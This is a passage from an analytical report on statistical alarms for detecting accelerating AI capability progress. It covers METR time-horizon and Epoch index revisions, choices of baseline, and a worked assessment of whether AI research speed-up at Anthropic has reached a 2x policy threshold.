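| 6 | 12 months | 1.8 | 17.6 | 97% | over 99% |

After six months, a doubling to 28 points a year is easy to detect because it is 3.5 standard errors above the baseline. A rise to 21 is only 1.7 standard errors above it, so the alarm probably won't go off. Detecting that smaller rise reliably takes about a year. By then the best score would be 7 points higher than the baseline predicts, which corresponds to more than one doubling of the time horizon by Epoch's rule of thumb.

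These delays are optimistic for several reasons. The calculation treats the baseline slope of 14 as exact. If it came from ten models with the same dates as the ECI records and a scatter of 1.5 points, its standard error would be about 1.1. Including this error hardly changes the six-month result, because the combined standard error rises only from 4.0 to 4.2. At one year, the combined standard error rises from 1.8 to 2.1, and the chance of detecting an increase in slope to 21 falls to 91%. Showing that the rate has more than doubled is much harder. After six months, the new slope would have to be about 37 to be two standard errors above double the old one.

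Successive records are not independent either. Several come from the same developer and may share methods, and a model can enter the series only by beating the previous record. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, warn that positive correlation between successive results can cause many misleading signals. In this example, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring residuals would raise the one-year standard error from 1.8 to 2.1. The residuals of the ten ECI records mostly alternate in sign, so they do not suggest a positive correlation, but ten points are too few to rule one out.

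The calculation also assumes that the trends are straight lines and that the date of the change is known. In the earlier example of a steepening curve, choosing the wrong curve produced an error of 3 points after a year, about as much as the twelve-month prediction interval allows. An observer who searches for the date with the sharpest bend will find large changes by chance more often than the calculated 2%.

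### Setting the threshold by cost

Most research on control charts uses a false-alarm rate equivalent to one in every 200 or 370 points. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise choosing the rate for each application instead, by comparing the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a missed one. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed change, and p the probability, given the data, that a real change has occurred. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M, and sounding the alarm has one of (1 − p) × F. The alarm should therefore sound when

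p > F / (F + M)

If a missed change is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the builder should accept an alarm that has only a 10% chance of being right.

Turning this into a slope requires an estimate of the prior probability of a change. Suppose there was a 5% chance that progress had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year and a 95% chance that it had not changed. Suppose also that four releases over six months have given a new slope with a standard error of 4.0.

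| Cost of a missed change relative to a false alarm | Slope that should set off the alarm | Chance of a false alarm if nothing changed | Chance of missing a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24.4 | 0.5% | 19% |
| 10 times | 21.7 | 2.7% | 6% |
| 100 times | 19.1 | 10% | 1% |

How much harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. A low threshold makes sense if they only run more tests, because a false alarm then wastes some staff time, but one that leads them to pause a training run is far more disruptive. A builder can set two thresholds on the same residual, a low one that starts an investigation and a high one that triggers more disruptive action. Even so, as Does and colleagues note, too many false alarms can lead people to ignore the alarm altogether.

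A false-alarm rate set per release also has to be acceptable per year. Zwetsloot and colleagues mention a system for monitoring mosquito counts whose designers allowed one false alarm every ten years, whether the data were yearly or monthly. Reasoning models have set about seven ECI records a year. At that pace, a 5% false-alarm rate per record would produce a false alarm about every three years on average. Allowing one every ten years lowers the rate to about 1.4% per record, which raises the upper threshold of the six-month prediction interval from 2.6 points to 3.8.

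### Reporting an alarm under several baselines

When several baselines are plausible, the report should give the result for each. For example, it should compare GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 with each baseline.

| Baseline | Expected score | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten records to February 2026, constant scatter | 163.8 | 166.4 | Alarm |
| The same line, with the larger measurement error of recent scores | 163.8 | 167.6 | No alarm |
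| Epoch's reasoning-model trend, with records to June 2026 | 165.3 | 170.8 | No alarm |

A fair summary would be that Astra scored above all three forecasts, but exceeded the allowed margin only for the forecast that assumes recent scores are as precise as older ones. This gives readers more information than saying only that the alarm sounded, and it shows which assumption to check next.

The builder should name the main baseline before the new score is known, because someone who chooses afterwards can nearly always find one that gives the answer they prefer. The builder should then use the other baselines to test how robust the result is. If the builder instead combines three baselines, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and counts an alarm under any of them, the overall rate can be as high as 15%, though it will be lower when the baselines share most of their data. Requiring all three to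 agree reduces false alarms but misses more real changes, because even the least sensitive baseline must raise an alarm. The choice between these rules should depend on whether false alarms or missed changes do more harm.

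## Revising a baseline without erasing a real change

There are two reasons to revise a baseline: an error in the data or method, or a change in the trend itself. Correcting an error applies to the whole history, because the old figures were always wrong. The replication of Chinchilla, for example, replaced the 2022 constants. When the trend itself changes, the old line is still right for the period before the change, so the builder should fit a new line only to data from that date onward.

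A baseline may need revision because its data were wrong or because the trend has changed. An analyst who mistakes a real acceleration for an error in the old baseline will remove the divergence that revealed it. Mistaking a data correction for a new trend leads to reporting an acceleration that never happened.

### Three corrections to the time horizon

When METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it added 73 tasks to its suite and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228. It also changed the description or the estimated human time of another 53. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the estimated growth between the two models rose from 26-fold to 61-fold. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which makes progress 26% faster (METR's figure of 20% is the fall in the doubling time).

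The new tasks could also have set off an alarm based on slope, such as one that sounds when the rate since 2024 is at least twice the rate since 2019.

| Edition | Doubling time since 2019 | Doubling time since 2024 | Ratio of the two rates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.0 | 196 days | 109 days | 1.8 | No alarm |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 196 days | 89 days | 2.2 | Alarm |

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR kept the old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. This may exaggerate the bend in the trend. GPT-3.5 stays at about 30 seconds while GPT-4 drops from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, so growth looks slower before GPT-4 and faster after it. If the new tasks would also have lowered GPT-3.5's horizon, part of the bend comes from combining values from two editions.

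METR's second correction, in March, concerned the method. For each AI model, METR fits an S-curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explains that the fitting program had penalized large values of β, which made every curve too flat.

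For example, suppose a strong model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks. Its success rate falls to 50% at 9 hours if β = 1 and at 11.5 hours if β = 0.9. For a weak model that succeeds on 10% of one-hour tasks, the flatter curve instead shortens the horizon, from 6.7 minutes to 5.2. The penalty therefore made growth look too fast. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

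Cutting a measured horizon by 20% lowers it by about a third of a doubling, which can be enough to stop it from triggering an alarm based on level. Suppose the baseline predicts a horizon of 8 hours, and the alarm triggers when a model is more than half a doubling above that, or 11.3 hours. A measurement of 13 hours triggers the alarm, but the corrected figure of 10.4 hours does not. The effect on the slope depends on the window. If only the newest model's horizon is cut by 20%, the measured growth rate falls by about 8% over a year in which horizons double every 89 days, and by about 4% over three years in which they double every 131 days.

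The third revision came from outside METR. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, examined the human times used to calculate the horizons. METR averages the times of people who completed a task and treats the average as exact. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in those times and for people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

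An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't change the slope, because it multiplies every horizon by that factor too and leaves the ratios between models the same. It also doesn't affect an alarm on level, provided that the baseline and the new model use the same human times. It does affect an alarm set at a fixed length, such as 40 hours, a working week. If horizons double every 131 days from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, they reach 40 hours in September 2026. That date moves to April 2026 if every horizon should be 2.3 times longer, and to February 2027 if every horizon should be 2.3 times shorter.

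ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that would change the slope. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who finish faster than a typical expert. If typical experts would need twice as long on the longest tasks but the same time on the shortest, recent models' time horizons would gain an extra doubling over three years, and the doubling time would fall from 131 days to 117. ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data that would settle this.

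| Revision | Alarm on level | Alarm on slope |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks, January 2026 | Can change: GPT-5 moves up by 0.6 doublings | Can change: 26% faster since 2023 |
| Corrected curve fit, March 2026 | Can change: recent models move down by up to 0.3 doublings | Changes little, except over short windows |
| Common error in human times, November 2026 | Changes if the alarm is set at a fixed length | Hardly changes |
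| Stronger people on harder tasks (untested) | Can change | Can change |

### How past ECI scores move

Past ECI scores also change between editions, typically by about a point for recent leading models, which can be enough to trigger or cancel an alarm. GPT-6 Astra scored 3.2 points above the line fitted to ten records, and the narrower threshold was 2.7, so lowering its score by one point would cancel the alarm.

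A slope calculated from just two models is less stable. OpenAI's o4-mini came out in April 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro seven months later. In Epoch's analysis of data to December 2025, they scored 144.9 and 154.0, which gives a slope of 15.4 points a year. Their scores in the September 2026 edition were 146.4 and 153.1, which lowers the slope to 11.3. A line fitted to a dozen or more models moves much less, because most of the individual changes cancel out.

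Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, a new estimate of either model can also stretch or shrink the whole scale. Suppose the two models are 2 units apart on the fitting program's internal scale, so one unit is worth 10 points. New benchmark results then raise GPT-5 alone and widen the gap to 2.1 units. GPT-5 must still score 150, so one unit is now worth only 9.5 points. A trend of 1.5 units a year drops from 15 points a year to 14.3, although no other model has changed. Anyone comparing a new slope with an old one should therefore calculate both from the same edition.

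### Frozen and rolling baselines

If the trend changes, whoever builds the baseline has to decide how long to keep the original fit. A frozen baseline keeps that fit, while a rolling baseline is refitted as data arrive.

Suppose an index has risen 5 points every half-year and stands at 120. From then on, it rises 10 points every half-year. The frozen baseline starts at 120 and adds 5 points every half-year. The rolling baseline adds the average gain of the previous four half-years to the latest score. The alarm sounds when a residual exceeds 3 points.

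| Half-years since the change | Score | Frozen baseline | Residual | Rolling baseline | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 125 | +5 | 125 | +5 |
| 2 | 140 | 130 | +10 | 136.25 | +3.75 |
| 3 | 150 | 135 | +15 | 147.5 | +2.5 |
| 4 | 160 | 140 | +20 | 158.75 | +1.25 |
| 5 | 170 | 145 | +25 | 170 | 0 |

With the rolling baseline, the alarm goes off twice and then stops, although progress is still twice as fast as before. Someone who looks only at the latest reading would conclude that nothing unusual is happening.

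A gradual acceleration may never set off the rolling alarm. If the half-yearly gain rises by one point each time, from 5 to 10, the rolling residual never exceeds 2.5, so the rate doubles in two and a half years without an alarm. With the frozen baseline, the residuals in the first three half-years are 1, 3 and 6 points, and the alarm goes off in the third.

But the frozen alarm keeps sounding after everyone knows that the rate has doubled, so it can hide a second change. Suppose the gain in the sixth half-year of the first example is 15 points instead of 10. The frozen residual is then +35 instead of +30, but the alarm is on in both cases.

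The remedy is to keep the old frozen baseline and start a second one. After the fifth half-year, the builder fits a new line of 10 points per half-year, starting from 170, and freezes that too. A score of 185 is 5 points above the new line, which triggers the second alarm. The old line still shows how far progress has moved from its original rate.

### The output gap

Economists have long worked with a residual that changes when the trend is refitted, called the output gap. It is the difference between what an economy produces and its potential output, roughly what it can sustain without pushing up inflation. Nobody can observe potential output, so economists estimate it, often by fitting a trend to past output. Central banks consider the gap when they set interest rates, so they need an estimate before later data show where the trend was heading.

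Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured how much such estimates change afterwards. They used US output data as published at the time, from the 1960s to the 1990s, and tried a range of methods for fitting the trend. For each method, they compared three estimates of the gap in a given quarter:

- The real-time estimate uses only the figures published by then.
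- The quasi-real estimate uses the later, corrected figures, but stops at the same quarter.
- The final estimate uses the corrected figures for the whole period.

The quasi-real estimates differ from the real-time ones because they use corrected data, and the final estimates differ from the quasi-real ones because they also use data from later quarters. Orphanides and van Norden found that the total revisions were about as large as the output gap itself and tended to persist from one quarter to the next. Data corrections mattered, but most of the revision came from adding the later quarters.

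This happens because a trend is hardest to estimate at its end, where there are data on only one side. A year of fast output growth may be a temporary boom or the start of faster growth, and we can only tell which from later years' data. Capability records have the same problem and far fewer observations. Someone building an AI alarm can repeat the test by saving each residual as first reported, then recalculating it twice, first with only the scores corrected and then with later models added as well.

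Later work is less pessimistic. Rochelle Edge and Jeremy Rudd (2016), in *Real-Time Properties of the Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, found that the Federal Reserve staff's estimates since the mid-1990s had been more reliable than earlier ones. James Hamilton (2018), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, proposed replacing that popular smoothing method with one that forecasts each quarter's output from data at least two years old and treats the forecast error as the cyclical part. Josefine Quast and Maik Wolters (2022), in *Reliable Real-Time Output Gap Estimates Based on a Modified Hamilton Filter*, found that a version of Hamilton's method gave more meaningful real-time estimates than the Hodrick-Prescott filter did.

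Hamilton's approach is similar to an alarm that compares each new model with a forecast made in advance. But small revisions are not enough reason to choose a baseline, because a line that nobody refits is never revised and can still be wrong.

### Rules to set in advance

The builder should publish the baseline before the scores that will be compared with it come out. The published version needs to include the formula, the unrounded constants, the data version, the list of models used, the threshold and the date.

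Every dated version of the data and of the baseline should remain available. Claude Opus 4.5 has had published horizons of 289, 320 and 293 minutes, so readers can't check an alarm that cites "METR's estimate" without giving a date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows the old and new editions side by side, and METR has published the data behind both.

When a benchmark changes, evaluators should run the old and new versions on the same models. In January, METR changed both its tasks and its testing software, but it also tested a few models under each combination of old and new. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes with the old tasks and old software. Changing only the tasks raised it to 116 minutes, and changing the software as well raised it to 119. This supports METR's conclusion that most of the revision came from the tasks. Changing only the software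 lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes, but METR's confidence intervals for these figures are wide.

Such comparisons are possible only while the old models are still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. It tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before they became unavailable. Anyone building a baseline who expects to change the test should therefore run the new tasks on old models early.

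METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. If a builder added many tasks like that to an older suite, measured horizons could fall without any model getting worse. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks, so that readers can check whether the time a task takes humans still tracks its difficulty for AI.

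After a correction, the builder should recompute past alarms and keep both results. For the twofold alarm on METR's data, the record would show that the alarm did not sound on the 1.0 edition but did on the 1.1 edition. Keeping only the second result would falsely suggest that people were warned at the time.

The builder should also decide in advance what evidence justifies a refit. One workable rule would require all of the following:

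- At least six record-setting models have come out over a year or more since the suspected change. In the earlier example, that was enough to catch a rise from 14 points a year to 21 in 97% of cases.
- The new line has predicted later records better than the old one, using forecasts made before those records.
- Both lines use the same edition of the data.
- A second measure shows the change too, if it has enough data to do so.

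Epoch AI warned that WeirdML V2 has little data from before reasoning models. Without the condition at the end of the last item, that shortage alone could block a refit.

A correction needs no such waiting period. If someone finds a mistake in the fitting program, the builder should fix it at once, whether the fix strengthens the current alarm or removes it.

### What to check after an alarm

Claude Opus 4.6, used here as a test case, has a horizon of 719 minutes, which is 0.74 doublings above the 431 minutes projected from Opus 4.5 at a doubling time of 131 days. A threshold of half a doubling would trigger the alarm. The checks below start with the errors that are easiest to find and end with the one that requires waiting.

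| Check | What changes | Residual in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 719 minutes observed, 431 expected | +0.74 |
| Input estimates | Allowing for noise in human times lowers the observed horizon to between 431 and 539 minutes | 0 to +0.32 |
| Data version | Using Opus 4.5's January figure by mistake raises the expected horizon to 471 minutes | +0.61 |
| Alternative baselines | METR's other two windows give 379 and 519 minutes | +0.92 and +0.47 |
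| Leaving out the public tasks | The observed horizon falls to 431 minutes | 0 |

A review should start with the input estimates, because the alarm is only as reliable as they are. These are the compute estimates for a baseline built on compute, the number of tokens per task for one built on prices, and the human completion times for METR's series. METR estimates that 80% of the times from individual attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest task times are likely to be overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain. The correction could also lower Opus 4.5's horizon, which would lower the expected value.

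The same check should include the interval around the score. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, which includes the predicted 7.2 hours. He concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact.

The data version takes only minutes to check. Here the mistake would have made the residual smaller without silencing the alarm.

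The result depends on the choice of baseline. With the trend since 2024, the residual falls just below the threshold. The choice matters more for long forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that they described the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

Next, the builder should refit the baseline repeatedly, leaving out a different model each time. If the alarm disappears when one model is left out, the alarm depends on that model's score. The projection in the table would fail this check because it starts from Opus 4.5 alone. A line fitted to all the earlier record-setters would be safer.

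The same can be done with groups of tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' horizons by 5% to 10% but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, to exactly what the baseline predicted. Almost all of the difference comes from a handful of AI research engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them. The high scores may therefore reflect a real improvement in AI research engineering, but one kind of work is too narrow a basis for a claim about the general trend.

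Two of the checks reduce the residual to zero or close to it, but this does not prove that the alarm was false. Each added check raises the risk of dismissing a real change. If four independent checks each have a 10% chance of wrongly dismissing one, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them will. The builder should therefore run every check and report the residual after each. The builder should also sometimes run the same checks on models that did not set off the alarm, because checks run only after an alarm can remove alarms but cannot find missed changes.

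If the alarm is still in doubt, the next release can help resolve it. Six months after Opus 4.6, the horizon would be about 19 hours if Opus 4.6's score was a fluke and the old trend continued. It would be about 31 hours if Opus 4.6 was a single real jump followed by growth at the old rate, and about 50 hours if horizons were now doubling every 89 days. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so it could not reliably distinguish the last two cases. Distinguishing them would require adding longer tasks and retesting Opus 4.6 and its predecessors on them.

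## A worked case: has progress at Anthropic doubled in speed?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. Its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, a 2x speed-up, works as a test for divergence. In autumn 2026 Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5x to about 1.7x, and METR then put it at 1.9x. These estimates are close enough to 2x that a modest change to the baseline can determine whether the threshold is met.

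### What the policy requires

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The automation of AI research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

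Anthropic has to compare the new rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate of the earlier period, which will usually be higher than the average rate and so makes the threshold harder to reach. But AI only has to be a plausible cause, and an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, so Anthropic could meet the threshold before a doubling is clear in the data.

Missing a change in the speed of progress would leave safeguards behind schedule. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its AI harder to steal. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

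The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, which also covers unreleased models. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the AECI's recent trend as 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15 points a year. These figures can't be compared directly with Epoch's 14 points a year, because a point on one index may not equal a point on the other.

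Earlier in the year, Anthropic had relied on weaker evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of how staff used the model. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A threshold on the rate of progress covers that possibility.

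### How Mythos Preview could be both a jump and an ordinary record

Such a threshold is hard to apply, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept growing at the old rate. He is sceptical of this reading but considers it valid.

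The same model can look like a jump on Anthropic's index and an ordinary record on Epoch's, partly because the two indexes date it differently. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post critical of Anthropic, the company's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that it had held Mythos back from February to June. Dating Mythos by its general release would place it four months later than dating it by when it was ready.

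Moving a score's date by four months can change whether it fits the trend. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5 on Epoch's index. That was 1.8 points above the line fitted to ten earlier records, and within the margin of 2.5. The line predicts 156.3 for February, so if Anthropic already had a model with the same score then, the residual would have been 6.2 points, well outside the margin.

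The residual also depends on which models are used to fit the trend line. Suppose Anthropic's models had been scoring 4 points below the industry trend, and its next model scored 1 point above it. Epoch's chart of industry records would show a residual of +1. A line through Anthropic's own models would show +5, because the new model also closed the 4-point gap with the industry. The two indices may also use different benchmarks, which would change the gaps between models' scores.

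Anthropic continued to estimate the speed-up in its system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of its new models. According to thezvi, it gave at least 1.5x in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, and about 1.7x in a later card for Haiku 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Both of Anthropic's figures are below 2x, but "at least 1.5x" is a lower bound, so it doesn't rule out a doubling.

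### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with a private one that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

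METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97x. An alarm with a threshold of exactly 2x would not have gone off, although 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold and the uncertainty is many times larger than that gap. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concluded that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

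The two findings are compatible. An early-warning threshold is useful only if models reach it before the danger is high, so a model can cross it and still be safe. The disagreement was about how to report a value that was almost at the threshold.

### METR's assessment of 5 November

METR published a second, larger study on the same day. Its staff had examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included interviews with about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

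Anthropic gave METR far more data than outsiders normally see. According to thezvi, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

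In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it.

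METR published three ranges for the speed-up, which describe different kinds of uncertainty.

| Estimate | Central value | Range | What the range allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9x | 1.5x to 2.8x (95% interval) | Statistical uncertainty in METR's main analysis |
| The same comparison, analysed in other ways | – | 1.1x to 2.9x | The choice of method and models |
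| METR's overall judgement, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2x | 1.3x to 3x | All the evidence, including the redacted part |

The interval for the main estimate excludes 1, which supports the claim that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster. But 2 is near the middle of the interval, so we can't tell whether the rate has doubled. If we treat the interval as a rough probability range, the odds of a doubling are about even. The interval also extends further above 1.9 than below it, which is common for a ratio of slopes.

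The choice of method can change the estimate more than statistical uncertainty does. The lowest of METR's alternative estimates, 1.1x, is hardly an acceleration, and it lies well outside the 95% interval of the main analysis. That interval holds only if METR chose the right models, period and breakpoint.

METR acknowledges that the baseline may be too low, because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. This caveat also appears in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the assessment's opening pages. If a fairer figure for the earlier rate were 18 points a year instead of 15, the recent 29 points a year would be a speed-up of 1.6x. This is a serious problem for the claim that the threshold has been crossed, since the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. But the baseline could also be too high. METR's earlier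 period runs until October 2025, so it may already include some help from AI, in which case the true starting rate was lower and the speed-up is larger.

The AECI measures only part of what the policy covers. The policy refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or language model can grade. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that performance on real research tasks lags far behind benchmarks. However, METR also noted that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

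### Public models and unreleased ones

METR's fit includes models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. According to thezvi, adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from 1.7x in the Haiku card to 1.9x.

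There is a good case for including unreleased models. Anthropic's researchers work with them, and a company's internal models can pull further ahead of its public releases while those releases stay on trend. If AI is accelerating research inside the company, the effect should appear in unreleased models first.

But mixing public and unreleased models can make progress appear to accelerate if they are dated differently. Suppose a company improves by a steady 15 points a year and releases each model three months after finishing it. A chart that dates public models by release and unreleased ones by completion will place the unreleased models 3.75 points above the public trend. If the chart includes unreleased models only at the end of the year, the company will appear to gain 18.75 points that year, or 1.25 times its true rate. To avoid this, the builder has to date every model the same way.

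The models differ in how much they could affect the result. dprkay points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. At 29 points a year, this gap is about three weeks of progress.

### A jump or a steeper slope

A single large jump can give nearly the same slope as a lasting acceleration. For example, suppose an invented index rises by 15 points a year, with a new model scored every two months from month 0 to month 12. Between months 4 and 6, the index gains an extra 10 points, then continues at the old rate. A straight line fitted to the seven scores has a slope of 27.9 points a year, which looks like a speed-up of 1.86x.

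| Months since the start | Score with one jump and the old slope | Fitted straight line | Line minus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 8.6 | +3.6 |
| 6 | 17.5 | 13.2 | −4.3 |
| 12 (end of the data) | 25.0 | 27.1 | +2.1 |
| 18 | 32.5 | 41.1 | +8.6 |
| 24 | 40.0 | 55.0 | +15.0 |

At the end of the data, the line is only about 2 points too high, which is less than the uncertainty in many models' scores. A year later, it is 15 points too high. Anyone who expected the new slope to last would then report a slowdown, even though growth had stayed at 15 points a year since the jump.

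Models that came after the jump can distinguish between the two explanations. For Mythos, these include the three unreleased models, and thezvi concludes that they rule out a jump alone. dprkay, who used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph with other trend lines, agrees but finds that a mixture of the two fits quite well. In that mixture, capabilities jump at Mythos and then grow at 1.63 times the earlier slope.

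The fall from 1.9x to 1.63x comes partly from assigning some of the gain to the jump, and may also come partly from moving the breakpoint. If the earlier period now lasts until Mythos, it includes the models that Anthropic released after October 2025, when METR's faster trend had already begun, and those models make the baseline steeper.

dprkay also tried delaying the change of slope. If Mythos sped up research, the benefit would take time to show in new models, because researchers have to learn to use it and then train something with the results. Starting the new slope ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview gives 1.69x.

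A line through the Opus models alone rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos line. The two rates cannot both last, because the Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may be training Opus models on the outputs of Mythos, which would help them catch up, but considers this only a partial explanation. The estimates of algorithmic efficiency showed that catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier, so the Opus slope is a poor basis for an alarm about the frontier.

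From these fits, dprkay guesses that the rate is now about double, but was closer to 1.5x for much of 2026. None of the refits has an uncertainty interval, and the models' scores have large error bars, so the difference between 1.63x and 1.9x is not by itself evidence that METR's estimate is too high.

### One company and its industry

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes models from other developers. If the recent rate is the same in both calculations, the earlier rate must be about 36% higher in the one that includes other developers.

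METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate the progress it was making, in which case 1.9x is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case their scores exaggerate the models' ability and 1.4x may be too low. Testing models on benchmarks that no developer has seen could help decide between these explanations.

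*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, offers another reason why a company's trend can differ from its industry's. Looking at each developer separately, nostalgebraist found that the 2024 acceleration in Epoch's record scores came mainly from OpenAI, which led the industry at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. The doubling appears on the ordinary ECI, without counting unreleased models.

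An example with invented numbers shows what follows.

| Period | Company A, points a year | Company B, points a year | Industry's best score, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-2024 | 7 | 8 | 7 to 8 |
| Mid-2024 to late 2025 | 14 | 8 | 14, once A leads |
| After late 2025 | 14 | 16 | 14, then 16 once B leads |

Company B's rate of progress has doubled, which sets off an alarm based on its own trend. The industry's best score has risen only 14% faster since 2025, because B replaced a leader that was already improving almost as fast. If the whole industry had doubled its speed twice, its best score would now be rising by about 28 points a year.

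Epoch's industry trend, still 14 points a year in September 2026, supports this account. But Epoch cannot include models it cannot test, so a recent acceleration inside the companies might not appear in its index yet.

The next table separates two claims, that progress sped up and that its rate at least doubled.

| Baseline | Estimate | Did progress speed up? | Did the rate double? |
|---|---|---|---|
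| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones (METR) | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) | Yes | Too close to call |
| Anthropic's models before the latest unreleased ones (Haiku 5.5 card) | About 1.7x | Yes | Probably not yet |
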